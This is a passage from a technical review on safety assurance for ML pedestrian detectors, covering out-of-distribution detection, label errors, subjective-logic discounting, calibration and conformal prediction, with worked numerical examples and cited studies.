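Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They let the required number of examples vary with the case, so a complicated road can require more photographs than a simple one. Ruling out overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is still not enough, because any finite set of photographs is consistent with infinitely many definitions of "familiar". But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance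 from every familiar one. The learner can then accept any image within that distance of a training image. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows.

Fog doesn't fit this condition well because it thickens gradually, and there may be no gap between the light fog in the training photographs and the thick fog missing from them. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if the probability density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs varies smoothly enough. Engineers who rely on either result should state its condition in the context of the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

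The doubt about evidence is whether tests show that the alarms work. Burton and Herd point out that unfamiliar inputs are rare and that the failures they cause are hard to separate from others. They suggest dedicated tests, including some with synthetic or altered images. A test with artificial fog can show how well the alarm responds to that fog, but it gives little evidence of how the alarm would respond to people carrying mirrors.

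*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that common methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure something else. Some measure how unsure a network is about which label to choose, but a network can be unsure about a familiar image and confident about a strange one. In tests on 14 image classifiers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, methods of this type also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

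Other methods measure how far the network's internal features for an image lie from those for the training images. This fails when the network has never had to learn the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Given one familiar image and one dog, a standard distance method would rate the dog as less familiar only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

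Larger models and more training data helped, but slowly. Another remedy, training the network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images with covariate shift. This makes it poorly suited to a pedestrian detector, which should detect pedestrians on a dark street as well as recognise that the street is dark.

The results also depend on the kind of anomaly. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detection methods on nine kinds of anomaly in a simulated lunar lander. Corrupted observations were easy to detect, but different methods were best for a stuck actuator and for changed dynamics. This agrees with Fang and colleagues' conclusion, although steering a lander is a very different task from recognising pedestrians.

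The doubt about inference is whether identifying unfamiliar images would make the detector fail less often. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this with a person detector and several monitors that reject images they classify as unsafe. The table shows the share of people the detector missed in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Average over six kinds of unfamiliar image |
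|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 70.9% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution methods | 34.5% to 34.9% | 67.2% to 70.2% |
| A monitor trained on the detector's own failures | 15.5% | 65.8% |

The standard methods made almost no difference on familiar photographs, because the people the detector missed were not in unusual images. The monitor trained on failures did much better, but it had the advantage of labels showing where the detector had missed somebody. Even it helped only a little on the unfamiliar images, which included sketches, tattoos and bad weather. The figures also exclude everybody in the rejected images, so a car would still need a safe response whenever the monitor rejects an image.

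Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to find out how often unfamiliar inputs occur in operation and how much they contribute to errors. Engineers can use those two figures to calculate the most that an alarm could reduce the failure rate. Suppose 0.5% of pedestrians appear in unfamiliar images and the detector fails for 20% of those pedestrians. These failures account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.86% failure rate, so a perfect alarm followed by a perfect response would reduce the rate to 0.76%. That would still exceed the 0.5% limit, mainly because of failures on ordinary nights.

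## Label errors and ambiguous ground truth

Engineers need newly labelled photographs to find out whether a detector's failure rate has risen on new roads, but those labels may be wrong too. "Ground truth" usually means the labels that engineers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Annotators write these labels and often disagree with each other.

### A figure behind a bus shelter

Suppose a test photograph shows a dark upright shape behind the glass of a bus shelter 45 m away. Some annotators label the shape a pedestrian and others don't. Their disagreement has three possible causes.

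| Reason | What happened | Assertion that it mainly weakens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | The person is visible to anyone who looks carefully, but some annotators hurried | The evidence: the test report counts misses correctly | A second look at the same photograph |
| The image doesn't settle the answer | The shape could be a person or a poster, and the pixels fit both | The inference from the test photographs to the road | Other information about the scene, such as later video frames or a lidar scan |
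| The concept was never settled | Everyone sees a woman sitting on the bench, but the instructions don't say whether she counts | The context that defines "pedestrian" | A decision about the definition, then new labels |

The second reason affects the inference because engineers tend either to delete such photographs, which makes the test easier than real driving, or to keep them with a guessed label, in which case some of the misses they count may not be misses. The third reason is part of the semantic gap.

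*Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) separates the first two reasons in a similar way. "Label noise" implies that the correct label is visible in the data but an annotator got it wrong. In ambiguous data, annotators disagree because nobody can fully observe the true label, for instance when a person is blurred, distant or mostly hidden.

### Telling the reasons apart

A vote among annotators doesn't show why they disagree. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which used five annotators, usually treats a four-to-one split as an error. In one photograph, four annotators labelled one road user a pedestrian and the next a bicycle, while the fifth gave the opposite labels, apparently by mistake. The paper calls a disagreement "soft" if some annotators were reluctant to label a difficult case, such as the gender of someone whose face and hair aren't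 visible.

The four-to-one rule can mislead because annotators can split four to one without anyone making a mistake. If 80% of careful annotators would label the shape behind the glass a pedestrian, a group of five would split four to one in favour of that label about 41% of the time.

Asking annotators better questions helps more. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) relabelled pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of street photographs. They replaced "Is it a pedestrian?" with two questions, "Is it a real human?" and "What is the activity?", and put each to at least 11 people. They then multiplied the share who answered "human" by the share who answered "walking, running or standing". The following example shows how this could work for two figures at the bus shelter.

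| | Shape behind the glass | Woman on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "human" | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share who answer "walking, running or standing" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The separate answers show that the annotators are unsure what the shape is, but know that the woman is human and disagree about what she is doing. The product does not show this difference, so engineers should keep both answers.

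Asking two questions took 57 seconds per figure instead of 38. It reduced the average width of the 95% interval for the result from 0.41 to 0.29, but collecting twice as many answers to a single question would probably have reduced it about as much.

### What audits have found

The best-known audit of test labels is Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten popular data sets of images, text and sound, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong. Their method had four steps:

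1. Obtain a model's probabilities for each example, using a model that had not trained on that example.
2. Compare the probabilities with the given labels to estimate how many labels are wrong.
3. Flag that number of examples, starting with those where the model most strongly prefers another label.
4. Show each flagged example to five people, and count the label as an error if fewer than three of them support it.

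On average, people confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The estimated error rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. For ImageNet, people confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels, or about 6%.

Only about half of those 2,916 were clear mistakes, where most people agreed on the model's alternative label. In 597 cases both labels fitted, in 293 neither did, and in 598 there was no majority.

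The method can also miss errors that the model's predictions don't reveal. When experts checked a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they disputed 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that ImageNet's true label error rate is closer to 20%. Most of the disputed labels were for photographs that fitted more than one category.

In driving data, the main problem is people and vehicles with no label. Penquitt and colleagues checked 1,497 KITTI photographs with 896 original pedestrian labels. Excluding very small figures and areas that KITTI users are meant to ignore, they found 228 pedestrians the original annotators had missed and another 156 with badly fitting boxes. Of the missed pedestrians, 137 were less than 40 pixels tall.

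*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit of four data sets. The audit increased the number of labelled objects by 60% in KITTI, 40% in COCO, 9% in Pascal VOC and 5% in Cityscapes. Much of the increase for KITTI came from tiny objects and from areas that its makers had chosen to ignore. The missing labels came to 2.4% of the original number when the count included only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that at least 80% of annotators agreed on.

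Experts who searched a sample of the KITTI photographs estimated that the new labels still missed 11.6% of visible objects, down from 41.5%.

### Errors in training and in testing

A good test will reveal the damage from label errors in the training data, just as it will reveal the damage from missing photographs of fog, but label errors in the test data make the test report less reliable. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues give training data and test data separate assurance claim points, so a reviewer can record each problem on its own.

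The worst case is when the training and test labels contain the same mistake. Suppose annotators labelled people behind bus shelters in detector A's training photographs but skipped them in detector B's. Engineers then test both detectors on 1,000 pedestrians in the open and 50 behind shelters.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in the open | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Missed behind shelters | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
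| Miss rate with complete test labels | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Miss rate if the test labels omit people behind shelters | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Correct detections that the incomplete test counts as false alarms | 40 | 5 |

With incomplete test labels, B looks better than A because it has the same miss rate and fewer false alarms.

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 networks on the whole ImageNet test, and correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking. But on just the photographs whose labels they had corrected, a large network called NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One explanation is that large networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes. This subset may also favour some networks over others, because the researchers found the photographs by checking where one network's predictions differed from the labels.

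The 2026 audit found a bigger change on KITTI. Three detectors trained on the original labels scored between 65 and 79 on average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects with few false alarms. With the new labels, they scored about 27. Grounding DINO, which can find objects from a text description, rose from 29 to 39. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the four data sets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO rose from fourth place to first.

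### Scoring against several labels

When a photograph doesn't settle the answer, engineers can keep all the annotators' answers instead of choosing one. They can then at least calculate how much the ambiguous cases matter. Suppose a detector missed 100 of the 2,000 clear pedestrians in a test and ignored 50 of the 60 ambiguous human figures.

| Assumption about the ambiguous figures | Miss rate |
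|---|---|
| None is a person | 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5.0% |
| Half of those ignored and half of those detected are people | 125 ÷ 2,030 = 6.2% |
| All are people | 150 ÷ 2,060 = 7.3% |

The deficit can be assessed, and the ambiguous figures could determine whether the detector meets its 7% limit. A lidar scan of the 50 ignored figures would be more useful than labels from 50 more annotators.

Penquitt and colleagues go further and compare the detector's probabilities with the annotators' votes. Their measure uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 60% of annotators choose "pedestrian" and 40% choose "background", while the detector gives 95% and 5%, the distance is

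(|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40|) ÷ 2 = 0.35

For objects that six detectors found in COCO, the average distance ranged from about 0.25 to 0.75. Detectors with better average precision weren't any closer to the annotators.

In a safety argument, a model's agreement with annotators is only indirect evidence. If 60% of annotators label a shape behind a shelter as a person, that doesn't mean that 60% of such shapes are people, and in any single case a person is either there or not. Annotators can also influence one another's results through the task design. For COCO's kitchen objects, showing annotators a proposed label raised its share of the vote by about 17 percentage points, though the effect was little or none for KITTI.

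### Discounting a test result

Subjective logic can also bring doubts about labels into the test result itself. With r successes and s failures, the belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u of an opinion are

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The expected success rate is b + u/2, because the usual setting counts half the uncertainty as success. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates, from which engineers can read a 95% interval. *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* uses the lower end of that interval as a cautious estimate.

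Discounting combines an opinion about the detector with an opinion about whether the evidence is trustworthy. If the second opinion has belief B, disbelief D and uncertainty U, then

new belief = B × b

new disbelief = B × d

new uncertainty = D + U + B × u

Distrust in a label turns both belief and disbelief in the detector into uncertainty. If a label is wrong, the test result based on it gives engineers no evidence about the detector, rather than evidence against it.

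Herd and Burton applied this to a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. The lower end of the interval was 95.6% for the test alone and 94% after they discounted for errors in the network's probabilities. They then discounted for how much of the operational design domain the data covered. The lower end fell to 91% with 99% coverage and to 70% with 90% coverage.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, use combined opinions to judge how much confidence such measurements give in a safety requirement. Here is a calculation of this kind for a pedestrian detector that must reach 98% recall:

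- In the test, it finds 39,800 pedestrians and misses 200, for a recall of 99.5%.
- A check of 1,000 labels finds 997 correct.
- The company that supplied the photographs states that they are 99.5% representative of the road.

The supplier gives no count, so the engineers must choose how to express its figure as an opinion. They use a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01, which gives an expected value of 99.5%.

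| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | Under 0.0001 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| After the label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| After the supplier's figure | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The detector meets the 98% target comfortably on the test alone, and narrowly after the label check. Adding the supplier's figure puts the lower end of the estimate below the target, and the opinion is then as uncertain as one based on a test of only about 130 pedestrians.

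The expected recall also depends on how much of the uncertainty the engineers count as failure. Counting half of it gives 98.76%, but counting only a tenth would give 99.4%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further experiments are needed to show how well the discounted results capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

### What the supplier's figure is worth

The supplier's 99.5% determines the outcome, but it is the only one of the three figures not based on a count. The engineers could have entered it in several ways.

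| How the engineers enter the supplier's figure | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| They leave it out, as if the photographs were certainly representative | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Belief 0.995, disbelief 0.005 | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Belief 0.99, uncertainty 0.01 | 98.76% | 96.3% |
| 199 successful checks out of 200 | 98.5% | 95.4% |
| Complete uncertainty, because they don't trust the supplier at all | 50% | 2.5% |

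The middle three rows take the 99.5% as given. The last row shows that the method can't fill the gap if that figure is worthless. In that case, the final opinion contains no information from the test, although the test still shows how the detector performed on those 40,000 pedestrians.

The engineers also need to know what "representative" means. If it means that 99.5% of pedestrians on the road belong to groups that the test samples fairly, then even a detector that missed all the others would have a recall of about 0.995 × 99.5% = 99.0%. If it means that the photographs include 199 of 200 listed conditions, the missing condition might be rain, with 5% of all pedestrians in it. A detector that missed all of them would have a recall of about 94.5%.

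Representativeness is a property of the whole data set, so checking photographs one at a time can't establish it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for such properties, with bias as the example. Engineers can use it to state how uncertain they are about a property, whereas the supplier gives only a percentage. To make that percentage useful, the supplier would have to define "representative", identify the road data it used for comparison and state how many cases it checked.

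### Errors on the hard cases

The label check seems better supported than the supplier's figure, and engineers can assess it without subjective logic. Three errors in 1,000 suggest about 120 errors among the 40,000 test labels. If all 120 had turned misses into apparent successes, the true recall would be 99.2%. The 95% interval for the label error rate extends to about 0.9%, or 350 labels, which would still leave recall at 98.6% or higher.

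But the errors may be concentrated among hard cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 pedestrians are distant or partly hidden, and the detector appears to miss 160 of them, or 8%. If all 120 label errors conceal further misses in this group, the true figure is 280, or 14%. Overall recall would barely change, but a separate claim about distant or partly hidden pedestrians could fail.

A bigger weakness is that the check covers only existing labels. If an annotator overlooked the figure behind the shelter, there is no label to check, and the KITTI audits suggest that this is the most common type of error. A useful audit also has to search the photographs for unlabelled people. For *CROWD* (2026), a data set of dashcam videos, the reviewer marked each automatically generated box right or wrong and also drew a box around every road user that had none.

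Software can help find label errors, but it tends to miss the same people the annotators missed. The methods that Penquitt and colleagues tested in 2025 missed up to 66% of the label errors, mainly because they start from a detector's suggestions. If both the annotators and the detector overlooked the figure behind the shelter, nothing prompts anyone to look there again.

This gives an entry for the record of deficits.

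| | People without labels in the test photographs |
|---|---|
| Assertion weakened | The asserted solution that links the test report to the claim about recall on the test photographs |
| What is not known | How many pedestrians have no label, and how many of those the detector missed |
| How far the claim could be wrong | If the detector missed all of them, 613 unlabelled people, or about 1.5% of the number labelled, would bring recall below 98% |
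| What would reduce the gap | New annotators who search a random sample of the photographs without seeing the old labels or the detector's output |

Until somebody does that search, the deficit can only be recorded, because nobody knows whether the number of unlabelled people is closer to 10 or 10,000. Suppose the new annotators search photographs that contain 2,000 of the labelled pedestrians and find 40 more people, 16 of whom the detector missed. Scaled up to the whole test, that makes 800 unlabelled people and 320 further misses, so recall is about 98.7%. Allowing for chance in the count of 16, recall could be as low as about 98.2%, which still meets the target.

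## Calibrated probabilities and conformal prediction as evidence

Many networks give a probability with each answer. Besides measuring a miss rate, engineers can use labelled photographs to check whether these probabilities match how often the answers are correct. They can also use the labels to turn the probabilities into sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 99%. Both results can serve as evidence in an assurance argument, but they support narrower claims than readers may infer from the figures.

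### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the objects that a calibrated pedestrian detector scores at 0.8 are pedestrians. Engineers can't check a single probability this way, because each object either is a pedestrian or isn't. As Kläs points out, they can only compare a set of estimates with the errors in that set.

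A common measure is the expected calibration error. Engineers group objects by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the share of pedestrians, and average the gaps according to group size. Suppose 600 objects score 0.1 and 5% of them are pedestrians, while 400 score 0.9 and 80% of them are. The error is

0.6 × |0.10 − 0.05| + 0.4 × |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.07

Calibration error doesn't measure how useful a network is, so a useless network can have none and an excellent one can have a lot. In this example, two networks score the same 1,000 objects, 300 of which are pedestrians.

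| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for every pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Score for every other object | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.4 |
| Result if the car brakes for scores above 0.5 | Misses all 300 pedestrians | No errors |

Engineers can repair B's scores by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0. No replacement would help A, because its scores are the same for pedestrians and everything else.

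Improving a detector's calibration may not fix its other problems. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on street scenes with artificial fog. Recalibration reduced one measure of calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

### From scores to sets of answers

Conformal prediction turns model scores into sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen average rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a trained network and some labelled cases that were not used in training.

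Suppose the radar finds 999 objects, and annotators label each one "pedestrian" or "other". The engineers want the set to leave out the correct answer at most 1% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. Give each object a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct answer. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
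3. Calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α), where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error target, and round up. Here 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score.
4. For a new object, keep every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.93, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 7%. An object given 97% for "pedestrian" and 3% for "other" gets the set {pedestrian}. If the probabilities are 80% and 20%, the set includes both answers, and the car might slow down as a precaution.

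The guarantee, apart from a technicality about tied scores, is

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the correct answer ≤ 1 − α + 1 ÷ (n + 1)

In this example, the probability is between 99% and 99.1%. If the new object is no different from the 999 calibration objects, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with theirs. The set contains the correct answer if that score is among the 990 smallest, which has a 990 in 1,000 chance.

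The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the network. A network that produced random scores would also reach 99%, but its sets would contain both answers for nearly every object. A coverage figure is therefore informative only if engineers also report the size of the sets.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that split conformal prediction needs no other assumption about the data. Independent random sampling from one distribution satisfies exchangeability. Calibrating on daytime photographs and then driving at night violates it, as does treating ten frames of each pedestrian as ten separate cases.

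### One calibration set among many

The 99% is an average over both new objects and the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A carmaker will probably calibrate once and then sell thousands of cars with the same threshold, so the coverage of that one threshold matters more than the average.

Angelopoulos and Bates give a beta distribution for this coverage, with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1) × α rounded down. With 999 cases and a target α of 1%, the parameters are 990 and 10.

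| Calibration cases | Threshold | Average coverage | Range that contains 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | 99% | 96.3% to almost 100% |
| 999 | 990th smallest score | 99% | 98.3% to 99.5% |
| 9,999 | 9,900th smallest score | 99% | 98.8% to 99.2% |

With 999 cases, about 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 99%. Engineers who want more certainty can choose a higher threshold. If they used the 995th smallest score as the threshold, about 97% of calibration sets would give coverage of at least 99%, but more answer sets would contain both answers.

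Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, used images of colon tissue to demonstrate the problem. They aimed for 90% coverage and calibrated the same network many times on different samples. With 10 cases per sample, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% the formula predicts. This shortfall disappeared with 200 cases per sample.

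Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that bound the error of a single calibration with a stated probability, such as the one Patel and Jung used for lidar detectors. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes another guarantee for a single conformal predictor.

### Missing everyone at night

Suppose nine of the 999 calibration objects are pedestrians at night, and these nine have the highest scores. The 990th smallest score then belongs to one of the other objects, so the threshold excludes all nine. If the same pattern holds on the road, the results could look like this.

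| | Objects | Sets that contain the correct answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians at night | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 9,900 | 100% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

Prediction sets can meet their average coverage target exactly and still leave out every pedestrian at night. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) warns that people sometimes mistakenly apply the guarantee to a specific set. The 99% is an average over many cases, not the probability that the car is right about the person now in front of it.

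Engineers would like conditional coverage, which means at least 99% coverage for every possible image. Barber and colleagues review proofs that no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. If the answer is a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, the method would have to give ranges of infinite average length for almost every input that is never exactly repeated. Any such input could be an exception to the pattern in the data, and a finite sample can't rule this out.

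A weaker requirement is that coverage reach the target in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to reduce the overall error target from α to α × δ. Even if all the errors fell in one group of that size, its error rate would be only α.

To meet a 1% error target in every group that makes up at least 1% of objects, engineers would set an overall target of 0.01%. They would need at least 9,999 calibration cases, and with exactly that number the threshold would be the largest calibration score. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this crude approach if it has to work for every possible group, so engineers have to decide which groups matter.

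### Choosing groups and allowing for change

Group-wise conformal prediction calibrates each chosen group separately. It requires exchangeability within each group, enough cases from each, and a car that can identify a new object's group. The nine night pedestrians are too few for a 1% target. The threshold would be the 10th smallest score (10 × 0.99 = 9.9, rounded up), but there are only nine scores, so every set for that group would have to contain both answers. Engineers need at least 99 cases per group for this target.

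Class-wise calibration applies the 1% limit to each true class separately, so pedestrians have their own limit instead of sharing one with all other objects. This is closer to what a safety claim needs, but the misses can still be concentrated at night. If 300 of every 1,000 objects are pedestrians and ten of those 300 are out at night, the prediction sets can leave out three pedestrians within the limit, and all three could be among the ten.

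Taylor and colleagues calibrated a detector separately for different conditions using conformal risk control, a related method that limits the average share of missed objects. They set the limit at 20% and used photographs taken in bad weather. With a single threshold, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% in every type, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

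Results were worse at night, when a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects in a second collection of photographs. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one and still make progress. The approach also requires information about the weather, and the study's camera-based estimators couldn't separate fog from other conditions.

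Other variants allow the calibration data to differ from the data met on the road. If only the mix of images changes, and engineers know the new mix, they can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration cases to match it. Alternatively, they can accept lower coverage, which falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

If pedestrians at night increase from 1% to 10% of objects and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.09, so coverage can't fall below 99% − 9% = 90%. The detector in the table would reach that limit because it handles everything except pedestrians at night. As Taylor and colleagues note, nobody knows the distance for real roads.

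How well a detector's uncertainty score separates correct detections from wrong ones doesn't show whether a threshold will still work in new conditions. When Patel and Jung applied a threshold from clear weather to rain, the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, rose from 9% to 17%. The score separated correct detections from wrong ones slightly better in rain than in clear weather, but wrong detections were more common in rain and were spread differently over the frames.

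### Conformal prediction in aviation

Aviation researchers have tried conformal prediction with certification in mind. A camera-based landing system has to find the runway and crop the image around it, and cutting off a corner of the runway can spoil the later estimate of the aircraft's position. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), some of them from Airbus, enlarged each predicted bounding box so that it would contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time. They divided the 30% error target equally among the box's four sides.

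Coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%, depending on the network and the method of enlargement. Each side of the box moved by 7 to 12 pixels on average. When a detection counted as correct only if the box contained the whole runway, average precision rose from about 1% to between 53% and 57%. Ordinary average precision fell slightly, from 97–98% to 93–97%.

This shows that a small correction can make a detector much more suitable for its task. The evidence is far from enough to certify a landing system, because the box may still cut off part of the runway in almost a quarter of cases. In addition, the coverage figure applies only to boxes the network has already matched to a runway, so it doesn't limit how often the network misses a runway completely.

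*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) is also early work. It presents a proof of concept for software that uses a prediction model, a comparison with similar past cases and conformal prediction to warn test pilots of danger in advance.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Sometimes a car needs the probability that one particular answer is wrong, rather than a set of answers. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019) introduced software that estimates this probability from outside the network. It builds on the onion model, which separates model fit, data quality and scope compliance.

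A wrapper uses a decision tree, a series of questions such as "Is it dark?" and "Is it raining?", to divide the intended scope into areas with similar failure rates. As *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) explains, engineers then estimate the failure rate in each area from representative data that they didn't use to build the tree. A separate part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the car is outside its intended scope.

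The following example with two areas assumes that the car has a 1% chance of being out of scope and that the network always fails when it is.

| Area | Failures in the calibration data | Upper limit with 95% confidence | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight and dry | 15 of 3,000 | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Dark and raining | 12 of 300 | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The final estimate for dark, rainy roads is 1 − (1 − 0.064) × (1 − 0.01), or 7.3%. Experts can read the tree and object to it, for instance because it ignores street lighting, but each figure is an average within its area.

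*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. Wrappers gave the most reliable probabilities for single answers, a task that conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of answers, a combination of both methods adapted best to easy and hard cases and came closest to conditional coverage. The German guidance on uncertainty in machine learning described in Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements. Fraunhofer IESE helped to develop both the guidance and the wrappers, so this is not an independent endorsement.

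### Dividing a target between inside and outside the scope

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues show how such figures can fit into an assurance argument. Their example is a network that recognises stop signs on German roads. The probability that the network misses a sign without a warning must be below 0.002, and they want 99.99% confidence in the statistical evidence.

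If the car never leaves its scope, the whole 0.002 is available for failures on German roads. A test with 100,000 images of stop signs would have to show fewer than 149 misses. But cars may cross into France, and the design of signs may change. Kläs and colleagues suppose that the network is out of scope in 0.0005 of cases and fails in all of them. The limit p for failures within the scope then follows from

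p × (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005 = 0.002

which gives about 0.0015.

They then add other evidence. A monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures in a test, so they can claim it catches at least 30% of failures. A GPS check detects most trips abroad. Wrong labels weaken the argument, because a wrong label might hide a miss. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, they assume that every wrong label hides a miss.

| Evidence in the argument | Limit for the test | Limit if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
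|---|---|---|
| Test only, always in scope | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Add out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Add the monitor for failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Add the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The structure lets developers compare very different improvements. Correcting all the labels might be easier than improving the network, and without the monitor and the GPS check it would triple the limit from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

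The 0.0005 is the least certain figure because it depends partly on expert judgment. If the true share of out-of-scope use were 0.002, it would use up the entire target, and without the GPS check no test result could show that the target is met. Kläs and colleagues also advise against counting on software meant to detect unfamiliar images in this calculation, because they see no way to measure its detection rate without a representative sample of everything outside the scope.

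### What a coverage result supports

Suppose the engineers calibrate on 999 pedestrians and want to conclude that the car responds safely to about 99% of pedestrians on the road. This table lists the premises they need and the deficit that remains for each.

| Premise | Where it belongs | Remaining deficit | Is it assessable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar finds every pedestrian, so each one gets a score | Inference from the network to the whole detector | Pedestrians the radar misses | Yes; if it misses 2%, the total could be 3% instead of 1% |
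| The calibration labels are correct | Evidence | Wrong or missing labels | Yes, after an audit that also searches for unlabelled people |
| The calibration cases and those on the road are exchangeable | Inference from the calibration data to the road | Repeated walkers and changes in conditions | Only for changes that engineers can name and measure |
| This calibration set is not an unlucky one | Evidence | Coverage below 99% by chance | Yes; it is probably at least 98.3% |
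| An average is good enough | Inference from all pedestrians to each group | Groups with much lower coverage | Only for groups that engineers have named and tested |
| The car responds safely to every set that includes "pedestrian" | Safety case for the whole car | Late braking, or braking for ghosts when a set contains both answers | Yes, with tests of the whole car |

If the data are exchangeable, conformal prediction provably achieves its target coverage on average, so the record of deficits needs no entry for this inference. The premises, including exchangeability, need separate evidence.

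Critics consider exchangeability the weakest premise. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating ensembles, argues that real data often violate it and that some conformal methods fail catastrophically even when the violation is slight. It adds that a method can have perfect average coverage while ranking easy and hard cases arbitrarily.

Proponents can reply that explicit assumptions are easier to monitor than implicit ones. Angelopoulos and Bates contrast conformal prediction with Bayesian networks, whose coverage relies on many unverifiable assumptions. Kläs and colleagues want engineers to write assumptions about test data into the argument as claims that need evidence. Herd and colleagues use contracts that state the assumed distribution of conditions such as weather and lighting.

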